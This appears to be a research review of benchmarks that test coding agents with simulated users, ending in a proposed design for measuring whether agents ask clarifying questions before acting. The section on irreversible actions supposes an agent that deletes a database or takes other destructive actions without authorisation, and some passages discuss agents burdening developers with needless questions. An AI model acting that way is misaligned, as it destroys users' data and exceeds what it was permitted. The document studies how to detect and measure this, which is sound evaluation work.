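| Model | All 58 tasks | 32 brief requests | 26 detailed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.6 | 90.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.0 | 87.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.2 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
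| GPT-6 Luna | 71.7 | 69.4 | 74.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 64.3 |

Opus came first on brief requests and GPT-6 Sol on detailed ones. If this holds up, the best model for a developer could depend on how much detail they write, and a benchmark with only complete requests would rank the wrong model first for people who write short messages. But each model attempted each task only once, and the two differ much less on simpler measures. On detailed requests, Opus met 65.1% of the goals, averaging 7.7 messages, and Sol met 63.5%, averaging 7.4. Sol's lead of almost eight points probably comes from a few sessions where it needed far fewer messages than the real developer had sent.

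The overall *SWE-WhatIf* ranking of five models agreed well with Agent Arena, which ranks models from real users' coding sessions. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement from −1 to 1, was 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the *SWE-Together* leaderboard. However, that difference comes from a single pair of models. *SWE-WhatIf* orders one of the ten pairs differently from Agent Arena, and *SWE-Together* orders two differently. Of the 120 possible rankings of five models, 5 would agree with Agent Arena at least as well as the *SWE-WhatIf* ranking does.

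### Replaying one's own session

In a final study, 16 people who use coding agents each supplied one of their own sessions. Four were software engineers and six had non-technical jobs. They predicted how three agents would rank, read replays with the agents' names hidden, and then ranked the replays. Fourteen gave a different order than they had predicted, and ten of them changed their first choice.

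These numbers are less impressive than they seem. Three agents can be ranked in six orders, so people who ranked the replays at random would change their order five times in six, or about 13 times in 16, and would change their first choice about 11 times in 16. The participants' comments are more informative. Twelve said that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session, although each replay lasted at most three turns and the agents worked on partly reconstructed code without network access.

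Participants marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three participants complained that their simulated selves kept insisting on a point they would have dropped.

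## Comparing simulated users with people

The people who replayed their own coding sessions recognized themselves in only about half of the simulated messages. But how much a simulated user sounds like a real one may not show how accurately it scores an agent. To check the scores, researchers have to run the same tasks with real people. The simulated user might produce the same success rate as people do, or it might only rank several agents in the same order. Matching the order is enough for choosing between agents, but fewer studies have tested it.

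### The same shop orders, with people as customers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people from four countries. The US participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), both divided into three age groups. Participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were aged 18 to 34. Most groups had about 40 people. Each participant read the instructions for 4 of 18 retail tasks and played the customer in a chat with GPT-4o. τ-bench's verifier scored the result.

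Seshadri and colleagues had first run each task five times with a simulated customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. This selection fixed the simulated success rate at 50%. The last column of the table shows how far the human and simulated rates differed, in percentage points, averaged over the six difficulty levels.

| Customer | Success rate | Average difference from simulation |
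|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50.0% | – |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The gap between the two US dialects remained significant after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people over 55, at 19 points, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

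For speakers of Standard American English, the average success rate matches the simulation almost exactly, but only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Among all US participants, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs. The way the tasks were chosen explains part of the first result. An agent that succeeds on a task 30% of the time will fail five runs in a row about one time in six, so GPT-4o probably failed some of these tasks in every simulated run by chance. Chance explains the second result less easily, but that result covers only three tasks.

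An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. This nine-point difference is larger than many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used a newer agent, GPT-5.2, and 165 tasks from the shop and the airline. They recruited 451 people, had three of them attempt each task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

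Some simulators came much closer. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success differed by about 8 points on average between one set of participants and another. It differed by about 10 points between GPT-4o and people, and by 17 between GPT-5.1 and people. GPT-4o predicted the agent's success with people nearly as well as a second group of people did, although it wrote very differently from them.

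Human results from role-play are also an imperfect standard, because a participant can misread the instructions, whereas a real customer at least knows what they want. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures. Some of these disagreements may come from faulty answer keys, and others from participants not noticing that the agent changed the wrong thing.

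### Why assistant models make poor users

Developers train assistants to write complete, well-organized and agreeable replies, and the models largely keep this style when they play a customer. In the conversations Zhou and colleagues collected, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs.

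In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". After an error, the participant tried a username, and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the customer with the same instructions, gave its details in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. A customer like GPT-4o makes the agent's work easier, because the agent seldom has to repeat a question or deal with a reply that doesn't answer it.

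In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that a stronger assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time and otherwise answered its own question, while the smaller GPT-4o mini stayed in the role 80% of the time. GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation when the real user had.

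Naous and colleagues therefore trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. It stayed in its role 94% of the time. A program that detects AI-written text gave its messages an average 80% chance of being human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. They also tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks that the simulated user revealed over several turns. The assistant scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

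Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks, so nobody knows which score is closer to the truth. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and an assistant can't meet requirements it was never given. UserLM-8b also added its own demands far more often (44% against 1%), such as that a function be called "rabbit". Real users do forget and invent requirements, but perhaps not this often.

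UserLM-8b did poorly as a τ-bench customer. Zhou and colleagues gave it 62 on a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, while GPT-4o scored 71 and people compared with each other scored 93. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. UserLM-8b had learned to write like a user from brief summaries of what users wanted, which evidently didn't teach it to keep track of the detailed instructions a τ-bench customer has to follow.

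### Making simulated users less cooperative

Telling GPT-5 mini to be vaguer and less patient was not enough to make it behave like people when Zhou and colleagues tried it on 50 tasks. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11% on the same tasks. But messages containing a dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with fewer than 2% of people's messages. More importantly, the average gap between the agent's success rate with simulated users and its rate with people grew from 18 percentage points to 29.

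*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) replaces the handwritten instructions with an automated search. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that invents personalities, such as a distracted commuter or a forgetful older customer. The search keeps the versions whose conversations come closest to real ones on 19 measures, including message length and how often the user objects. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, human judges rated these simulated customers as human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulated customer.

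This shows that the new customers sound human, but the comparison doesn't include the agent's success rate with each kind. The study trained two agents, one on conversations with standard customers and one on a mixture that included the new personalities, and had 36 people try both in 239 chats. The agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of the tasks, and the other completed 29.5%. The "23%" improvement in the paper's summary is relative, and the absolute difference is about seven percentage points. If each agent had about half of the chats, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

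Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran a larger test of the same idea with 283 people. They trained two copies of a small assistant, one with a model told to play a user and the other with a model trained on real users' messages. The first copy's scores with its simulated user rose during training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the second copy to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time. On a separate benchmark of real requests, however, the two copies did about equally well in maths and coding, where the user's manner probably matters less than the assistant's ability.

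### Matching human ratings in SimulatorArena

SimulatorArena tests whether assistants get the same ratings when simulated users take the place of people. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants, either getting tutored on a maths problem or working on a document such as an email or a blog post. The people rated each assistant out of ten. Simulated users then did the same kinds of task, and GPT-4o rated the assistants based on those conversations.

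The simplest simulated users knew only the task and some background. Others also had a profile that GPT-4o extracted from a real person's conversation. The profile could include what the person knew, what they wanted in the document, and habits such as how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. Agreement in the table is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

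| User | Maths: agreement | Maths: words per message | Maths: cost | Documents: agreement | Documents: words per message | Documents: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no profile | 0.61 | 90 | $0.06 | 0.55 | 124 | $0.14 |
| Simulated, with profile | 0.77 | 24 | $0.09 | 0.70 | 58 | $0.10 |
| People | – | 16 | $5.33 | – | 33 | $6.50 |

The best simulated user for maths was GPT-4o with a profile of the person's conversational habits. For documents, GPT-4o did best with the full profile, and replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the agreement to 0.74. Both cost less than 2% as much per conversation as the human conversations.

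Perfect agreement wasn't possible, because GPT-4o's ratings of the real conversations correlated with people's own ratings at only 0.83 in maths and 0.89 in documents. The maths result of 0.77 is close to that limit. Two people working on the same maths problem with the same assistant also gave ratings more than one point apart in 56% of cases. No simulated user could predict individual ratings well given this much variation, so Dou and colleagues averaged over groups of conversations.

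The agreement may be lower in ordinary use. The correlations compare 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type, so a simulated user raises the correlation somewhat just by finding hard problems harder than easy ones. In document creation, people rated all the assistants about equally except two weak ones, so a simulated user can match their ratings largely by spotting those two. A profile may also record a person's irritation with a bad assistant as a lasting trait. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* describes how this leads the simulated user to criticize good work too. If it is then tested with the same bad assistant, it will agree with the original person because it is critical in general, not because it has judged the assistant correctly.

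### A randomised study with and without a chatbot

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) compared models alone, people alone and people using a model on the same questions. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a standard single-turn benchmark. They published their analysis plan in advance and paid the 650 participants a small bonus for each correct answer.

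The study assigned each person at random to a subject, a set of 12 questions and one of two models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Participants answered three questions without help, then nine with the chatbot, and decided for themselves what to type. A randomly chosen half had to attempt each of the nine questions alone before consulting the chatbot. Chang and colleagues also gave every question to each model 50 times with no person involved.

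GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate on average than Llama alone. When people used the models, its lead was 9 points, or 5 among those who had first tried the question themselves. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, while people with Llama did about as well as Llama alone. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that people leave things out of their messages, which hurts both models, but also catch some mistakes, which helps Llama more because it makes more of them.

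A model's own accuracy on a question also only weakly predicted how well people did when using the model, with a correlation of about 0.45. If people had matched the model's accuracy, the correlation would have been at least 0.88, even with measurement error.

Chang and colleagues then trained a simulated user on some of these conversations. On questions it hadn't seen, its results correlated better with those of real people than the untrained version's did, by 0.22 to 0.26. Data from people doing the same kind of task can evidently make a simulated user more accurate, at least for short questions with one right answer. Both of the models people used are now old, and a stronger one might lose less accuracy when people use it, so the gaps may be different for current models.

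### When the order of the models can be trusted

A simulated user that adds ten points to every agent's score still ranks the agents correctly. The ranking can be wrong if an easy user helps some agents more than others. Suppose one agent asks good questions and succeeds 70% of the time with any user. Another never asks questions, and succeeds 75% of the time when the user volunteers every detail but only 55% when the user doesn't. Testing with a simulated user that volunteers every detail would rank the second agent higher, even though the first does better with people who don't. Tests of clarifying questions are especially prone to this error.

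The studies by Seshadri and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues don't show how common such reversals are, because people in each study interacted with only one agent. ChatBench tested only two models, which were far apart in ability. SimulatorArena, which tested nine assistants, gives the most direct support for using simulated users to rank assistants. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* adds some further support from 351 real sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games with an agent. Of the six simulators it compared, SimulatorArena's ranked the agents most like a reference ranking, but a different simulator matched the original users' behaviour most closely.

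Two further studies suggest that rankings become unreliable when agents are close, though neither used people's experience as the reference. *GAUGE* (2026) had an LLM judge rank 25 customer-service agents and compared the result with an automatic check of their work. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.93 when a different company's model played the customer. But among pairs of nearly equal agents, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked 12 search systems with simulated users and compared them with an official ranking by the US standards institute NIST. Kendall's τ was 0.66 overall, but for the six closest systems it was 0.33 on one year's data and 0.87 on the next year's. Simulated users therefore can't reliably rank close competitors, which are the ones developers mostly want to compare.

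Testers also need to notice when a simulated user is biased. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or stopping too early, and tested whether the quality checks from four earlier studies would detect them. No study's checks detected more than six. All four sets missed a simulated user that favoured one agent, even though its bias changed the agents' ranking. The paper's own checks detected all ten faults, but the same researchers chose the faults and designed the checks.

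### Simulated developers

There is much less evidence for coding agents. Most of it, including the similarity tests in *SWE-WhatIf*, compares what simulated and real developers write. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), an LLM judge compared simulated follow-up messages with the real developers' messages in 171 replays. In 60%, the simulated message contained every requirement in the real one, in 30% the two partly overlapped, and in 11% they had nothing important in common. These figures leave out 39 replays in which the simulator, the developer or both wrote nothing substantial, so they don't show whether the simulator speaks up at the right time.

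A simulated developer may also be too helpful when it does reply. In Ask2Decide, a simulated user left out the correcting fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans, compared with 43% for people. An agent that relies on corrections instead of questions would therefore look better in simulation than it would with people.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* also tested its invented personalities on short programming tasks, using real developers' sessions from SWE-chat as the reference. The personalities raised a classifier's average estimate that the user was human from 31% for ordinary simulated users to 83%. How much a developer reveals, and when, largely determines whether an agent needs to ask questions, but the score for similarity in disclosure hardly changed, moving from 57 to 58 out of 100. Real developers scored 93, though part of that gap may come from comparing short exercises with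 work on whole projects.

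## How to build a test for coding agents that ask before acting

None of the benchmarks described so far has every part of the design below. The table shows which parts follow published tests and which are proposals.

| Part of the design | Basis |
|---|---|
| Tasks the agent can solve when fully informed | Published practice (*Ambig-SWE*, HiL-Bench) |
| Trial runs to confirm that a removed fact matters | Published practice (Pu and colleagues); ten runs instead of three is a proposal |
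| The same fact in the request, in the code or only with the user | Proposal |
| A simulated user with fixed knowledge | Published practice; the rules for unforeseen questions are a proposal |
| Full, hidden, asking allowed, asking required | Published practice (*Ambig-SWE*) |
| Answers that arrive unasked | Published practice (Gulati and colleagues); combining them with the other conditions is a proposal |
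| A price for questions, in minutes | Proposal |
| A log of irreversible actions | Proposal |
| A small trial with developers | Proposal |

### Start with tasks the agent can finish

If an agent fails a task even with all the information, the task can't show whether a question would have helped. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on TiGanEval, a benchmark of 64 software and research tasks. Eight models completed 61–83% of the tasks when the instruction was complete. The other four, all smaller, completed at most 16%, so their results with incomplete instructions mostly reflect weak coding.

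A reasonable target is a success rate of 60–90% in the full condition. Testers should choose the tasks with one set of runs and measure the agents with another, because agents will have passed some tasks by luck in the first set. All agents should get the same tasks, preferably from private or recent code that they can't have memorized.

### Remove one fact and check that it matters

Suppose the developer who wants retries in the download function has a hosting provider that blocks an address after five failed attempts, so the function should try exactly four times. The verifier uses one fake server that fails three times and then delivers the file, and another that always fails and counts the attempts. An agent that guesses three attempts, a common default, will fail.

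Removing only one fact from each task avoids a problem in HiL-Bench, where an agent that finds three of four missing facts usually fails the task, just like an agent that finds none.

To confirm that the missing fact matters, the tester runs the incomplete task about ten times and keeps it only if the agents usually fail. The tester then restores the fact and checks that they usually succeed. In TiGanEval, an agent replays each task and sorts the failures into those caused by faults in the task and those caused by limits of the tested agent. People then review every task to check that each requirement allows only one correct behaviour. That check matters here too, because if both four and five attempts were defensible, an agent could fail for making a sensible choice.

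### Put the same fact in three places

If every task lacks something, an agent that always asks will look ideal. Each task should therefore come in three versions with the same verifier:

- In the request: the developer writes that the function should try four times. The agent has no reason to ask.
- In the repository: the request leaves out the number, but a note in the project explains the provider's limit. The agent should find it without asking.
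- Only with the user: the number is not in the request or the project. The agent should ask.

The repository version matters because such gaps seem to be common. Liu and colleagues examined 100 SWE-chat sessions and found that 56% of first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project. The 52% may be too high, since it is easier to see that a requirement could have been inferred once the user has stated it.

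Every TiGanEval task leaves out information that the agent can find in the project. In the main example, a user whose payments keep timing out asks for a module that retries them. The logs show that most of these payments went through, so a careless retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, so asking them wouldn't help.

The eight stronger models completed 53–67 percentage points fewer tasks with the incomplete instruction than with the complete one. The drop is large partly because an agent must meet all five requirements to complete a task; the share of individual requirements met fell by 23–43 points. The researchers audited 100 failed runs, and in 21 of them the agent had run a test that showed the violation but never fixed it. An agent can therefore fail the repository version because it didn't use the evidence it had, and testers should report these failures separately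 from failures to ask.

Testers also need a rule for what counts as a question. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues count any explicit request to the user for information, scope, constraints, approval or permission that the task needs, even if the agent continues without an answer. They exclude rhetorical questions, private reasoning and optional offers of further work. Requests for permission should have their own category, because an agent may often ask for approval but never ask what the user wants.

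A question is needless if the request or a short search of the project would have answered it. *Ask Questions If Underspecified*, a Claude Code add-on from Trail of Bits, encourages questions but makes a similar exception for details the agent can find with a quick, low-risk read. The simulated user should still answer needless questions, as a real developer probably would, and the tester can deduct points for them later.

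### Decide what the user knows

The simulated user needs a fact sheet for each task, with the missing fact, the reason for it, a few related details and a list of things the user doesn't know. A script with fixed rules, as in *ClarEval*, is the most repeatable way to simulate the user, but it may not recognize a question phrased in unexpected words. A language model that only picks among stored answers, as in HiL-Bench, is a good compromise.

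Published tests differ in how the simulated user answers questions that aren't on the sheet. In Pu and colleagues' test, it tells the agent to use its best judgement. In HiL-Bench it replies "irrelevant question", and in *Ambig-SWE* it says it doesn't have the information. "Irrelevant question" may encourage the agent to keep asking, because it reveals that a list of relevant questions exists, while "use your best judgement" may encourage it to stop.

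It would be better for the user to reply "I don't know" when asked about anything the developer wouldn't know, and "either is fine" only if the verifier accepts either choice. After a pilot run, a person should read all the unforeseen questions. If one concerns something the verifier checks, the task has a second gap and needs repair. The tester then freezes the sheets and runs every agent again.

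A simulated user must be able to type its own answer to a multiple-choice question. If the agent offers two, three or five attempts and the correct answer is four, a simulated user that can only pick an option will give a false answer. Anthropic allows programs that answer Claude Code's questions to type their own answers.

Finally, the tester should check whether the simulated user reveals information it shouldn't. Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 of their simulated user's messages five times each and read them all. In 96% of cases, the message contained exactly the information the user was allowed to give.

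### Five conditions and an invented result

Each agent attempts the user-only version in four conditions and the complete version in a fifth. The scores in this table are invented.

| Condition | What the agent gets | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The complete request | 70% |
| Delivered | The incomplete request, then the missing fact unasked | 66% |
| Asking required | The incomplete request; it must ask before its first edit | 62% |
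| Asking allowed | The incomplete request; it may ask | 54% |
| Hidden | The incomplete request; nobody answers | 30% |

The agent lost 40 points when the fact was missing and got 24 back when it could ask:

share of the gap recovered = (54 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 60%

The simpler ratio of the asking score to the full score is 54/70, or 77%, but it also counts tasks that the agent solves without any answer. An agent that never asked would still get 30/70, or 43%. Another agent with a full score of 70%, a hidden score of 50% and an asking score of 54% would also have a ratio of 77%, although it recovered only 20% of the gap. The share of the gap recovered becomes unstable when the gap is small, so testers should always report the three scores with it.

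The other two conditions help explain the missing 16 points. Success rises by 8 points when the agent has to ask, which suggests that it can use answers but often doesn't decide to ask. If the score had stayed at 54%, the problem would lie in its questions or in how it used the replies. Success rises by another 4 points when the agent gets the fact without asking, so some of its questions probably didn't ask for the right information. The agent loses the last 4 points because it gets the fact later and in a separate message.

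This breakdown holds only if nothing else differs between the conditions. The hidden condition should therefore use the same ask tool and instructions, with a simulated user who is always away. Otherwise a warning about missing information could raise the asking score by itself, as it may have done for Pu and colleagues. Claude Code offers a realistic model for simulating an absent user. According to Anthropic, its questions normally wait for an answer, but users can set a time limit of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. When the time runs out, Claude is told that the user may be away and continues on its own judgement.

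The conditions unavoidably differ in whether the agent has to ask, and having to ask might itself make an agent more careful. The agent should be free to read the code before asking, since otherwise it may not notice that a fact is missing. In the delivered condition, the fact should arrive at about the point where agents usually ask, because *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* found that timing can matter.

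### Charge for the questions

An agent can raise its success rate by asking about everything, so the comparison needs a price. If L is the time a developer loses to a failed task and q the time one question takes, then:

cost per task = (1 − success rate) × L + questions per task × q

This example also uses invented figures. Agent A, from the table, succeeds on 54% of tasks and asks 0.6 questions per task. Agent B succeeds on 60% but asks 3 questions per task. Each failure wastes 60 minutes.

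| Time per question | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 28.2 minutes | 27.0 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 29.4 minutes | 33.0 minutes |

B takes less total time than A only when a question takes less than 90 seconds. Testers should publish this break-even time, because developers differ in how much time they lose to an interruption.

The control tasks also change the result. Suppose half of all requests are complete and both agents solve 70% of those, but A averages 0.1 questions per complete request and B averages 2. The break-even time per question then falls from 90 seconds to about 50. The proportion of complete requests in the test should therefore be close to the proportion in the developers' real work.

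The same calculation works on published results. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), the percentage of issues solved was 3.6 points higher with GPT-5's questions than with those from CLARITI trained without the relevance reward, but GPT-5 asked 2.9 more questions per issue. If a failure wastes an hour, these extra questions are worth asking only if each takes less than about 45 seconds. The finished CLARITI did at least as well as GPT-5 with fewer questions, so it was better however long each question takes. Asking more questions often brought no further improvement, or even lowered the success rate, because some answers added irrelevant information.

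A developer can answer a multiple-choice question in seconds, but one that requires reproducing a bug may take ten minutes. One call to Claude Code's ask tool can also contain up to four questions. A more careful formula would penalize each interruption and each question separately.

### The margin of error with 100 tasks

With n tasks and one run of each, the 95% margin of error for a success rate p is about:

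1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The invented score of 54% on 100 tasks has a margin of error of ±10 points. If the asking and hidden conditions used different tasks, the 24-point difference between them would have a margin of ±13 points.

Using the same tasks in both conditions usually reduces this margin, because hard tasks are hard in both. Suppose the agent solves 28 tasks only when it can ask and 4 only when it can't. The difference is still 24 points, but the margin falls to ±10. The share of the gap recovered is much less certain, because it combines the errors in all three scores. For the invented 60%, the margin is about ±29 points with separate tasks and around ±20 with the same tasks and plausible overlap. A simple way to calculate this margin is to draw 100 tasks at random from the 100, allowing repeats, recompute the share, and repeat several thousand times.

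Running each task several times reduces the uncertainty that comes from chance. If 70% of the variation in the paired difference comes from chance within single runs, five runs per condition reduce the ±10 points to about ±7. Even unlimited runs would leave ±5.5, because the result also depends on which 100 tasks were chosen, and only adding tasks reduces that uncertainty. In TiGanEval, repeating the whole evaluation with two models usually changed the main scores by only a few points, but every repeat used the same 64 tasks.

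Agent B's six-point lead could therefore easily be chance, and so could the eight points that Agent A gained when it had to ask. Running 100 tasks five times in each of the five conditions and in the repository version takes 3,000 runs per agent. At about $5 per run, which is what Claude Opus 4.8's single-turn runs cost in SWE-Interact, the total would be about $15,000. A tester with less money could skip the delivered and required conditions, but would then not know why an agent falls short.

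### How current products ask

Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* explains that the company built Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool to make the model better at asking questions. Each call contains one to four questions with two to four options each, and the user can also type an answer. A tester can connect a simulated user without changing the harness, because Claude Code can send the questions to an outside program and wait for its reply.

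Several settings could spoil such a test. If the tester gives Claude Code a list of permitted tools that leaves out AskUserQuestion, Claude can't ask. Subagents, to which Claude can delegate work, don't have the tool at all. The starting mode matters too. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions now start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user. This mode also nudges Claude to continue without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. Automated runs instead start in manual mode, where Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the tester has arranged for something to approve it. A benchmark that keeps this default may test a mode that few developers use, and may count refused edits as poor coding.

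Codex has a planning mode in which it gathers context, asks clarifying questions and builds a plan before it writes code, according to OpenAI's *Best practices*. OpenAI recommends this mode for complex or ambiguous tasks. OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)* tells the agent to chat its way to a detailed plan. Planning instructions from early 2026 also separate facts the agent can discover, which it should look up first, from preferences, which it should ask about early. The repository and user-only versions of a task test this distinction.

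The instructions are different outside planning mode, where the standard prompt in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* has a "bias to action". The agent makes reasonable assumptions and doesn't end its turn with clarifications unless it is truly blocked. Codex's question tool at first worked only in planning mode, a limit made explicit by a change recorded in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex code. A later change listed in *Codex CLI* enabled the tool in the default mode. A software update could therefore give the same model a way to ask, so testers should record the version and mode of every harness.

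GitHub (2026) and Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describe similar planning modes, each with a tool for asking questions.

A planning mode doesn't guarantee better results. Liu and colleagues added a planning phase for three models in TiGanEval. One model completed as many of the 64 tasks as before, and the other two completed two and three fewer. The planning agents often stopped exploring too early. The users in this test didn't know the missing requirements, so the result is weak evidence about planning with a user who does.

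### Default instructions or encouragement

OpenAI advises people who run evaluations with Codex to increase its autonomy or tell it that the session is non-interactive, while noting that real users may want more clarification. This advice is reasonable for benchmarks with tasks that are fully specified, but following it in a test of whether an agent asks questions would suppress the behaviour the tester wants to measure.

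The main result should come from runs with the product's default instructions, in the mode developers normally use, because these show how the agent will behave for them. A second set of runs should add an instruction that encourages questions, worded the same way for every agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* has suitable wording. If a request is ambiguous or underspecified, it invites the agent to ask up to three precise questions or give a few interpretations with clearly labelled assumptions. Unlike the warnings in several published tests, this wording doesn't suggest that the current request is unclear.

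The runs that encourage the agent to ask questions have to include the control tasks. If encouragement raises success by 10 points on incomplete tasks but adds two needless questions to every complete task, many developers will prefer the default.

Models also differ in how readily they ask questions by default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely to ask where earlier models would have made assumptions, and includes prompts that make it ask less. Astra also tends to keep working after it asks a question. A test should allow such questions and penalize them less than questions that halt the work, since the developer can answer when convenient.

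### Actions that a question can't undo

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear out the old test database, and the project has two databases that fit that description. The agent empties one and then asks which one the developer meant. If the agent emptied the wrong one, the developer has lost the data, but the unit tests may still pass.

To detect unauthorized actions, the tester can put decoys on the isolated machine, such as a fake production database, mail server and shared repository. Before the test, the tester lists the actions that can't be undone. During the test, software logs each attempt at one of these actions and when it happened. An attempt counts as unauthorized if neither the request nor an earlier answer permitted it, and the agent gets no credit for asking afterwards.

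The test should report the rate of unauthorized actions separately from the success rate, because in a combined average a few extra solved tasks could hide a deleted database. Huang and colleagues already separate runs that finish the task without breaking a rule from runs that finish it but break one. Measuring rare unauthorized actions takes many runs. An agent that takes none in 100 runs could still have a true rate as high as 3%.

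The log should record attempted actions as well as completed ones, since the harness may block some attempts. OpenAI says Codex always requires approval for calls to connected tools that carry a "destructive" label, but this works only if the tool's maker added the label. In Claude Code's optional mode for accepting file edits, Claude can also delete files in the project folder without asking the user.

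A user's approval is weak evidence of consent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of approval prompts. A simulated user who approves everything would be fairly realistic, but most harmful actions would then count as authorized. The tester could count an approval only if the prompt made clear what the user would lose.

Edits that are easy to undo should carry no such penalty. OpenAI suggests that GPT-6 Astra finish the work it is already authorized to do before it asks, so that the user can review something concrete. A rule against any edit before a question would penalize that approach. Edits that turn out to be wrong will show up as rework.

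### A small trial with developers

A small trial could have 20 developers do four tasks each, for a total of 80 sessions, with one of two agents assigned at random. No developer should see two versions of the same task. The developers first read the fact sheet, then write to the agent in their own words.

With 40 sessions per agent, the margin of error for the difference between two agents' success rates would be about ±22 points, so the trial could reveal only a very large error in the simulated ranking. The trial is more useful for checking the simulated user's replies, because a reviewer can compare them with the developers' replies to the same questions. If the developers supplied the missing fact in 70% of their replies and the simulated user did so in 95%, the original scores probably overstated the value of asking, and the tester should make the simulated user less helpful and run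 the agents again.

The trial also provides real data on how much the agent's questions burden developers. Software can record how long each answer takes, and the developers can mark which questions they would rather not have received. They can also read the wrong guesses from sessions where the agent didn't ask, and estimate how long each would have taken them to notice and fix.
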